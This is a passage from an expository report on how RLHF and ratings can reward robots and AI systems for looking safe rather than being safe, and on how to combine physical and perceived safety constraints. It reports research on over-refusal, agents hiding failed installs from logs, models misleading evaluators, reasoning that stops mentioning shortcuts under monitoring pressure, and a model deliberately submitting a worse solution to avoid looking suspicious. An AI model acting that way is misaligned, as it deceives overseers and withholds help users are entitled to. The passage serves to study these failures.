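Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. Airavata resembles the raters of the 100 clips because it refused many harmless requests and still answered some harmful ones. In another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because prompts that mention Jewish people are often hateful.

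*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Harmful training requests also contain harmless parts, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and the model learns to refuse those too. The researchers rewrote harmful requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of the rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them.

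Developers usually add ordinary requests with helpful answers to prevent this. Xue and colleagues found that about 22,000 such examples did little, and the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 examples based on the cleaned-up requests instead, it refused 1%. Like the pan clips, these examples contain the cue without the harm. Even with these examples, the model still refused 59% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, compared with 17% before safety training. On one test, the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%.

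Giving the model reasons also helps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a training set into a stock phrase and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. The stock phrase, like a press of the stop button, gives no reason. Models that learned only from the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

Some newer models still have difficulty with context. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take speech as input, using spoken requests that sound harmful on their own but are harmless given the background sounds. Qwen3-Omni refused 49% of these requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45%.

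Leading models now refuse few harmless requests on most topics, but some have separate filters that still block many. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own tests showed that the model very rarely refused harmless requests on topics such as users' wellbeing. But Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters redirected many harmless requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent set of tests, mostly with science questions. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes a security specialist's complaint that even a request to write secure code counted as cybersecurity work.

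The same specialist thought it better to start with strict filters and loosen them than to let dangerous requests through. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the release, argues that without the filters people would have had the older model for all their questions instead of perhaps 5% of them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

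### Loud and quiet actions by software agents

Software agents, which run commands and edit files as well as answer questions, can also refuse too much. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Models that handle harmful requests well don't always over-refuse. Anthropic reports that in ordinary conversation, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

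Such tests mostly concern whether the agent should do what the user wants, but an agent can also cause damage while carrying out an innocent request. Suppose an administrator asks one agent to shut down a frozen server and erase a test disk that has already been backed up. The log is full of words like "kill", "force" and "wipe", but the administrator owns the disk and loses nothing. Another agent is asked to synchronize two folders. Its log ends with "sync complete", but it has copied in the wrong direction, overwriting this month's files with last month's and deleting everything that was new.

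A rater who skims the two logs may well flag the first and approve the second. An agent trained on such labels would learn to treat authorized work as unsafe and deleting the files as safe. To label these cases correctly, the rater has to check who authorized the action and compare the files before and after, because how alarming a log sounds is poor evidence of whether the action was authorized or what it changed.

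### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If raters give only one overall judgement of each answer, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, and the model can't learn how they did it. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) has raters judge helpfulness and harm separately.

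In Safe RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximize reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, as a robot does with a cost budget. If one answer to the Python question gives the right command and the other refuses, a rater can mark the first as more helpful and both as safe, so these labels don't train the model to refuse.

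Safe RLHF works only if the harmlessness labels are right. If raters mark a harmless answer as harmful because it contains the word "kill", the cost model will learn that mistake. For a robot, designers would have to split the harmlessness label again, into one label for physical danger and another for whether the behavior alarms people. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* criticizes Safe RLHF for needing a separate type of label for each objective, when people's preferences normally mix several. That objection is fair for existing data, but designers collecting new data can still ask separate questions.

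### Hazards that nobody listed

A system that ignored human labels and used only measurements of danger would avoid false alarms like the pan, but it would miss every hazard its designers had not thought to measure. In the experiments by Santos and colleagues, a robot that relied on its own map of obstacles drove through an area marked off with caution tape because the tape was not on the map. With the spoken warning and a safety filter, it went around the area, which took 26 seconds instead of 18.

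People can also recognize problems they could not put into a formula. Feldman and colleagues mention that it is hard to specify how a surgical robot should handle soft tissue, or which camera images will cause a robot to drop something. A person watching can stop the robot when it goes wrong. Gu and colleagues note that many robots that learn by trial and error can't avoid a destructive action until they have tried it or something similar, so a person who intervenes first may prevent damage.

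For some constraints, the person's word is enough to establish the constraint. If a family doesn't want the robot on the exercise mat while somebody is working out, no measurement could show they are wrong. The same is true of a reader who says the pan makes them uneasy, as long as the designers record this as unease and not as a risk of injury.

The labels for the 100 clips are also useful, despite their errors. Suppose the designers' own checks catch five of the ten dangers but miss two of the four that the raters flagged. Adding the labels raises the number caught from five to seven. Someone has to review all 22 flagged clips to find those two, but designers who discarded the labels because 82% of the flags were false alarms would miss them.

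## How training can reward looking safe over being safe

People's labels can point designers to dangers that nobody had listed, but using the labels as a training signal can make them less reliable. A robot that loses reward whenever a rater marks its behavior unsafe may learn to avoid the danger, or may only learn to hide it from the rater. Raters misjudge some behavior from any robot, and training can multiply those mistakes because it favors dangerous behavior that raters mistake for safe.

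### Why hiding a danger can pay

Suppose a home robot carries an overfull pot of hot soup past someone in a chair. A rater watches a video of this and scores how alarming it looks, and training subtracts that score from the robot's reward. Because the rater can score only what the video shows, the penalty falls on visible signs of danger, such as soup slopping over the rim, and only indirectly on the danger itself.

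The robot can reduce those signs by pouring some soup out before it sets off, which makes the trip safer. It can also turn so that its body blocks the camera's view of the pot, which leaves the soup as likely to spill as before. Either action lowers the alarm score, which is the only signal the training procedure uses.

Hiding a danger is sometimes harder than removing it, and sometimes impossible. A robot driving toward someone's shins can't easily disguise that. But turning around to hide soup takes less time than pouring it out, and training reinforces whatever scores best among the behaviors the robot has tried. If the robot tries enough variations during training, it will find the cases where hiding is easier.

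Suppose each unit of visible alarm costs the robot one point and so does each second of delay:

| What the robot does | Cost of the delay | Alarm removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours out some soup | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blocks the view | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Does both | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Blocking the view scores higher, 8 points to 5. Once the pot is out of sight, there is also no reason to pour out any soup, because pouring loses 5 points and gains only 1. The person in the chair may even be worse off than before, because they can't see the pot slopping and so won't know to pull in their feet.

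Now suppose the designers sometimes check for hiding, catch it with probability *p*, and fine the robot 20 points when they do. Fixing the danger then pays better if

$$8-20p<5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.15$$

*p* depends both on how often somebody checks and on whether they recognize what they see, so 15% is harder to reach than it sounds. If the designers review one trip in five from a second camera and spot the trick in half of those reviews, *p* is only 0.10 and hiding still increases expected reward. A penalty of 40 would halve the required probability to 0.075.

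The fine also gives the robot a reason to hide the danger better. Suppose it can drape a cloth over the pot. This loses the robot 2 points, removes the same 9 units of alarm, and is caught by only one check in twenty. If the designers check every trip, the expected fine is 1 point and the net gain is 6, which is again more than the robot would gain by pouring out the soup.

### What a rater infers from a partial view

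Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general version of this result for RLHF. Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything that happens. In their model, a rater sees only part of a run and guesses the rest. If *G*(*s*) is the true value of a run *s*, *o*(*s*) is what the rater sees of it, and *B* is the probability that the rater gives to each possible explanation *s*′, the run appears to be worth

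$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

With enough comparisons from such a rater, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>, which may not have the highest average *G*. A rater overestimates a run if *G*<sub>obs</sub> is higher than *G*, and underestimates it if *G*<sub>obs</sub> is lower.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less but its true value is lower, so it gives up real performance to make a good impression. Their theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In that case, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best, the selected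 policy must show at least one of these faults.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the user reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point to the user. The agent can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard any error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts one more point.

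Suppose installing CUDA works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure, for a total of −5, or never tried to install it, for a total of 1. When the agent hides a failure, the user therefore estimates the total as the average of the two, −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
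| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is best for the user, but RLHF selects the agent that discards them, which is an example of deceptive inflation. With these rewards, RLHF stops favoring this agent only if the user is more than five-sixths (83%) sure that a silent log hides a failure.

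Suspicious users create the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA has a 10% chance of working and the user is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the user values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding a failed one. A home robot might similarly learn to stop and turn its head before every movement, even in an empty room, if raters mark it down whenever they can't tell that it has looked.

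Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm exactly what the user could not see and what the user would infer. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four of their test cases. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the user's feedback can't be used to work out how much each kind of installation is worth.

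The theory assumes that the user doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. A user who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the agent correctly on average, even without seeing anything. No real rater can do that, but people who work with a robot for months may notice that it keeps turning its back when it carries soup.

### A simulated hand and misled evaluators

A case much like the blocked view occurred in 2017, when OpenAI researchers used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. Lang and colleagues cite this as an early case of raters misreading what they saw. The OpenAI researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

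The problem with the hand would have been visible from the side. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied errors that people miss even when they can see the whole output. The study used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with standard methods and did nothing to encourage deception.

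They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's careful judgements of similar arguments and one based on votes from a public website where people compare chatbots.

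| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, website votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the reward based on careful judgements, evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

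After training, incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests. The programs tended to pass these tests, so evaluators often missed the errors. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake easily.

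When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

No human judged any program during training, so the result for programs is less direct than it looks. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which agreed with the evaluators about as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The models were also tiny by today's standards, and people with an hour per program would have caught more errors. But a rater who scores hundreds of clips of a kitchen robot won't have an hour per clip either.

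### A penalty on written reasoning

Today's leading language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get a high score without doing the task properly. If training penalizes the model for writing down such a plan, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

To estimate the effect of this kind of pressure, Google analyzed a small existing run in which training had acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

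If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, so pressure on the reasoning is probably why the original model stopped mentioning them. But the result comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

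A penalty on visible reasoning can also work as intended, at least for a while. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had a second model read an agent's reasoning and included its verdict in the reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better aligned. With heavier training, they kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. The robot with the soup might likewise at first learn to pour some out, and only later learn that turning its back is quicker.

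### Selection and deliberate deception

The model controlling the simulated hand almost certainly did not represent the camera. People preferred the clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, so training strengthened the movements that produced them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from reward-seeking. It calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

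The distinction matters for testing. If the robot turns its back only because training selected the movement, it will do so even in an empty kitchen, and a second camera will expose it. A robot that acts on beliefs about who is watching could instead pour out the soup whenever it notices the second camera.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

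| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers needed the model to believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the leaders wanted. Otherwise, a well-meaning model might follow the grader because it reasoned that users want whatever the grader rewards. They used invented documents instead of stating in the prompt what the grader rewards, because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test.

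The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept its promise nine times out of ten. A developer who saw only that behavior might conclude that the model was honest, when it kept its promise that often only because it expected a reward for honesty.

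There are also signs that models manage how they appear. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). These results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from adding one sentence to one task.

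Plain selection can be the harder of the two to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in that activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

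### Does this happen with robots and cars?

Direct evidence from physical machines is scarce. All of these experiments used language models except the one with the hand, which was simulated. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot might behave differently around people, rearrange its surroundings to avoid being watched, or sweep trash under the rug when told to clean. These examples are hypothetical, and the evidence Sinha and colleagues cite for deception comes from other AI systems.

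The problem is likely to carry over to robot training. Raters often judge robots from short videos, and a fixed camera has blind spots. Simulators also let a robot try far more variations than it could in a real kitchen. The driving software that learned to avoid crashes by swerving in physically impossible ways exploited a flaw in its simulator rather than a rater's blind spot, but it shows that this kind of training leads software to exploit loopholes.

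Physical dangers eventually hurt people, and injuries are harder to hide than bad arguments, but they may be too rare to correct the robot's behavior. Suppose hiding the pot leads to one soup burn in 10,000 trips. Hiding earns 3 more points per trip than pouring out soup, so the penalty for a burn would have to exceed 30,000 points to make hiding a bad choice on average. Even then, the robot would have to cause burns in training, or in simulation, to learn from the penalty.

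Robots and cars can also reduce alarm by switching off their own warnings. The beeper on a reversing robot is meant to alarm people so that they get out of the way. If every startled glance counts against the robot and training can change when the beeper sounds, the easiest way for the robot to improve its score is to keep the beeper silent. A car trained on its passengers' unease could similarly learn to delay a warning chime. Designers can prevent this fairly easily by keeping warnings out of the learned policy.

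Passengers in a car can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but many will be reading or using their phones. They notice a jolt but not a short gap to the truck in front. Their ratings would therefore reward smooth braking but not a safe following distance, even though no one had hidden anything from them. A car that learned only from those ratings might brake very smoothly and follow too closely.

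A company can produce the same effect without training a robot, by picking the version of its software that customers rate highest. If looking safe and being safe are unrelated, this still tends to favor safer versions. Suppose 100 versions vary equally and independently in how safe and how reassuring they are, and customers' ratings reflect the sum. The top-rated version will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations safer than the typical one, compared with 2.5 if the company chose by a perfect measure of safety. Choosing by ratings makes the product less safe than a random pick only if reassurance varies more than safety does and comes largely at safety's expense, as it does when the robot blocks the view of the pot.

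### Calming behavior that is hard to fake

Much of what calms people also makes them safer, or is good evidence that they are safe. A robot that slows down near someone needs less distance to stop, whatever that person feels about it. The delivery robot that moved aside 8 m before reaching people could respond that early only if something had detected them. Sinha and colleagues say that legible motion makes people feel safer. It also gives them accurate information, provided the robot then goes where its motion suggested. In the soup example, fixing the danger scores better than hiding it whenever the fix lowers the score by less than 2 points, so penalizing alarm would make the robot safer in many ordinary cases.

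A useful test of a behavior is whether an unsafe robot could do it just as easily. A robot must detect people to give way to them reliably, but it can gaze warmly at them or dance without knowing how to avoid them. Training may also weaken signals that used to be reliable. If raters reward the robot for keeping to the side of the corridor, it may learn to drive along the wall all day, and would then look considerate even to people it had not noticed.

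Replacing the rater's approval with a fixed comfort limit can also reduce the problem. A limit on measured jerk or speed gives the robot less to exploit, because it can't lower its measured speed or jerk by turning its back. In the driving software, the comfort limits built into the controls ruled out the impossible swerves that had inflated its safety score. Once the robot is within the limit, it also gains nothing by seeming gentler.

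These benefits depend on measuring something physical. If the designers limited visible alarm to 2 units per trip, the robot could meet that limit by blocking the view, which leaves 1 unit and takes 1 second instead of 5. A speed limit avoids this problem, but a robot can obey it while carrying a pot of soup filled to the brim. The rater would have noticed the soup, as long as the robot had no reason to hide it.

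## Using physical and perceived safety together

Neither measured limits nor people's reactions catch every danger, so designers have good reason to use both, but they have to decide how to combine them.

### Four ways to combine them

Suppose a robot is choosing between several actions. For each action, *T* is the time it takes, *P* is the probability that it injures someone, and *A* is the probability that it alarms someone.

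A blended cost adds these together, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total:

$$\min\ T+w_P P+w_A A$$

The weights *w* set how much injury and alarm count. This design fails when the weights let small gains outweigh a serious danger. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score higher than a parked car.

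Larger weights would correct those scores, but sometimes no weight gives the designers what they want. Suppose a robot can carry a pan past someone's chair at normal speed in 20 seconds with a 40% chance of a flinch, pass slowly in 35 seconds with a 30% chance, or go through the hall in 60 seconds with none. The designers will accept a 30% chance, so they want the robot to pass slowly. If they count a flinch as less than 100 extra seconds, passing at normal speed has the lowest total, and if they count it as more, going through the hall does. The slow pass never has the lowest total. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that fixed weights can fail in this way. They also point out that lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, while anybody can see when a developer relaxes a stated limit.

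Designers can instead set two separate constraints:

$$\min\ T\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\le d_P,\ \ A\le d_A$$

The robot then passes slowly, as the designers wanted. This design fails when no action meets both limits. The robot then needs a fallback, and a bad one can kill someone. In the fatal Tempe crash, the software withheld braking because avoiding the pedestrian would have exceeded its limits on deceleration and jerk.

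Another option is a hard constraint on physical danger with a soft cost for alarm:

$$\min\ T+w_A A\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\le d_P$$

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for caregiving robots along these lines. The researchers write the hard constraints in advance, and a language model writes soft ones to suit the user and the situation, such as not blocking the television while feeding someone. The controller drops a soft constraint if it conflicts with a hard one. In one example, the hard constraint keeps the robot at least 10 cm from people while it cuts with a knife. Few people would feel safe at that distance, so the soft constraints matter a great deal.

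This design fails when the designers leave a danger out of *P*. If they forgot about hot soup, a person's fear of the overfull pot counts only as a preference, and saving a few seconds may outweigh it.

Finally, designers can use alarm only as a trigger for investigation:

$$\min\ T\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat P\le d_P,\qquad \hat P\leftarrow\hat P_{\text{checked}}\ \text{after an investigation}$$

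Here *P̂* is the current estimate of the danger. When someone is alarmed, the robot records the episode and a person investigates it. The estimate changes only if the investigator finds it was wrong. A false alarm like the flinch at the pan takes some of the investigator's time but doesn't slow the robot.

This design fails when the danger is real and the investigation is slow. Suppose the pan's handle has come loose, somebody notices and is alarmed, and each trip now has a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone. If the robot makes 20 trips a day and the investigation takes three days, there is an 11% chance of an injury during the investigation. The design also does nothing for the packer whom a robot arm startles 14 times a day, because every investigation would find that the arm stays a safe distance away.

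A sensible default is to combine a hard constraint on physical safety, a soft penalty for alarming people, and investigations of what alarmed them. The penalty makes the robot a little gentler immediately, and the investigations show whether the hard constraint needs to change. If someone is badly frightened and nobody knows why, the robot can stop that task until a person has investigated, provided that stopping is safe.

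### Gentle or hard braking

Suppose someone steps in front of an automated car, which can brake gently or hard. The table adds up alarm and collision probability, first with equal weights and then with collisions counting ten times as much:

| | Alarm | Collision probability | Total, equal weights | Total, collisions × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| Hard braking | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

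With equal weights, the car brakes gently and accepts a one in five chance of hitting the person. If collisions count *w* times as much as alarm, hard braking wins when

$$0.1+0.2w>0.9+0.01w\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>\frac{0.8}{0.19}\approx 4.2$$

Any sensible designer would choose a weight far above 4.2. But if the car learns one cost from clips that people mark "unsafe", the weight depends on how often the raters marked hard braking and how often they marked near misses, not on a designer's choice. The weight needed also varies between emergencies. If gentle braking had only a 0.02 chance of a collision, *w* would have to exceed 80.

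Two separate constraints would rule out both actions if the limits were, say, 0.05 for collisions and 0.5 for alarm. If the alarm limit applies to the average over many trips, the car can brake hard when it has to and still meet a strict limit, because one emergency stop in 1,000 trips adds only 0.0009 to the average.

A strict ranking compares collision probabilities first and uses alarm only to break ties. It selects hard braking without needing any weights. Taken literally, though, it would also select hard braking to reduce the chance of a collision by one in a billion, which would make the ride miserable for passengers.

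Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by giving each rule a tolerance γ. If ρ is the risk of breaking the rule, only the excess counts:

$$r_{\text{risk}}=\max\{\rho-\gamma,\,0\}$$

Actions within the collision rule's tolerance count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules such as comfort can decide between them. If every action exceeds the tolerance, the car takes the one that exceeds it least.

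The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the ranking. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches people on a sidewalk 25 m ahead. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. Slowing gently is reassuring but raises the chance to 1 in 100, because some people think the car is letting them cross, and it cannot stop in time. If the tolerance is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car should keep its speed. If the tolerance is lower, the car should brake to a stop or move a metre sideways, depending on how far it may leave its lane.

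Designers can also learn the ranking from people. *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts driving rules into ranked groups, with collision avoidance above passenger comfort in its example, and describes an algorithm that swaps the groups' positions to fit people's preferences between recorded drives. If those people judge a drive by how alarming it looks, the algorithm could move comfort above precautions that they don't notice. Designers should therefore fix the top of the ranking themselves.

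### How close a humanoid may come

*CALM* reports figures that designers can use to set a limit based on people's reactions. In its experiment, 41 people, recruited from a university community and about 25 years old on average, each sat while a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked straight toward them at 0.4 m/s. They pressed a button to stop it at the closest distance they still found comfortable. Each person did this eight times, in a narrow and a wide room, with the robot's arms in four positions, from hanging down to reaching 45 cm forward.

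The robot stopped 62 to 66 cm away on average with its arms down and about 98 cm away with them fully extended, measured from its center to the center of the chair. People kept it 36 cm farther away in the narrow room and 31 cm farther away in the wide one when its arms were extended. The extended arms added 45 cm, so the robot's hands ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to people than the front of its body had been with the arms down.

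*CALM* turns these stops into boundaries. At the 80% boundary, four in five people would not yet have stopped the robot. That boundary was 0.88 m with the arms down, 1.18 m and 1.26 m in the two middle positions, and 1.47 m with the arms fully extended.

Suppose the robot has to come within 1.10 m of someone. With its arms extended, it would have to stop at 1.47 m. If it lowers its arms there, the predicted chance that the person stops it falls from 20% to about 4%. It can then continue to 1.10 m, where the chance is about 8%. A robot that used the 0.88 m boundary for every arm position could reach 1.10 m with its arms extended, but the predicted chance of a stop would be about 36%. These figures are calculated, and no participant saw the robot lower its arms during an approach. The movement itself might startle people.

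The researchers keep physical safety as an independent hard constraint, based on factors such as the robot's speed, braking and sensor errors. They are right, because the 0.88 m boundary shows only what people will accept. If the robot needs 1.2 m to stop safely, it has to stay 1.2 m away, even from someone who would let it come closer.

They also treat milder discomfort as a soft cost, separate from the chance of a stop. People did seem to feel some discomfort that their use of the button didn't reflect. In the narrow room, 36 of the 41 people felt more constrained by the robot, and their pupils were larger, but they did not stop it detectably farther away.

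An 80% boundary lets the robot come closer than one person in five wants. A limit on injuries that failed one person in five would be unacceptable, and even for alarm it matters whether the same people are affected each time. If they are, a frightened hospital patient will be frightened at every visit, although the average for the ward looks fine. If a random fifth of patients were uneasy at each visit, about 90% would be uneasy at least once in ten visits. The people in the experiment could also press a button, which a patient in bed may be unable to reach.

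The 80% boundary is therefore best used as a starting point for people the robot has not met. Once someone has stopped the robot, it should keep farther away from that person. A hospital would need its own figures, because the experiment tested only seated volunteers and one slow robot that always approached from the front.

### Personal settings and bystanders

A robot can adapt to each user, for instance with a personal exponent like the one Pandey and colleagues estimated. This adaptation should change only the soft cost. A user may let the robot pass closer than most people like, but the physical constraint should stay the same.

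Some experimental driving systems come close to this. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger can ask for a comfortable or a fast ride. The comfortable mode penalizes jerk and gives less reward for speed, while the penalty for collisions stays similar. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise keeps the collision penalty separate from the passenger's preferences.

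But the risk can change even if the penalty stays constant. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points. If saving a minute earns 1 point, the car would accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision to save that minute. In a fast mode where a minute earns 3 points, it would accept three times the risk. Pedestrians would bear part of that risk, though they didn't choose the mode. A hard constraint on collisions would prevent this, because the passenger's choice of mode could not change the constraint.

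Bystanders also have no say in settings that affect only how safe they feel. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked people what mattered to them in judging whether streets with robots were safe. One man said the robot seemed to block the way on a very narrow road. A woman worried about collisions because she found it hard to predict where a humanoid or a delivery robot would move. Knowing that the robot's owner had chosen the settings would not reassure either of them.

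The robot should therefore apply a user's setting only to that user, and a more cautious default to everyone else. If *d*<sub>phys</sub> is the distance needed for physical safety and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the setting or default for person *i*, it should aim to keep this distance from them:

$$d_i^{*}=\max\{d_{\text{phys}},\,d_i\}$$

Suppose physical safety requires a robot to stay at least 0.8 m from people, the owner has chosen 0.5 m, and the default is 1.5 m. The robot then keeps 0.8 m from the owner and 1.5 m from a guest. In a narrow hallway it may pass the guest at 1 m if it would otherwise block the way, but never closer than 0.8 m. The default has to be soft, or the man who eats with a robot arm in a café would have to stop eating whenever a stranger sat down nearby.

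Designers should base the default on bystanders' reactions, because the people a robot serves may tolerate it coming closer, as they did in the staged evacuation.

### Informing people or only calming them

A robot can also reduce alarm without changing its path, by signaling what it will do. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends signals that come early enough for people to respond, in addition to mechanical and control safeguards. Such signals can make people physically safer as well as calmer, because people then know where not to stand. Sinha and colleagues suggest that robots explain their intended actions, so that people form accurate ideas of how the robots behave.

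A soothing voice might reduce alarm as much as information does, without telling people anything. Designers can distinguish informing from manipulating by testing whether people judge safety more accurately or only feel calmer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that trust is warranted when a system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test this by varying the system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. They could do this safely with robots by using video or virtual reality.

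The results need a measure that separates accuracy from calm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard one to score how well people find errors in AI-assisted work. Applied to alarm, it is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

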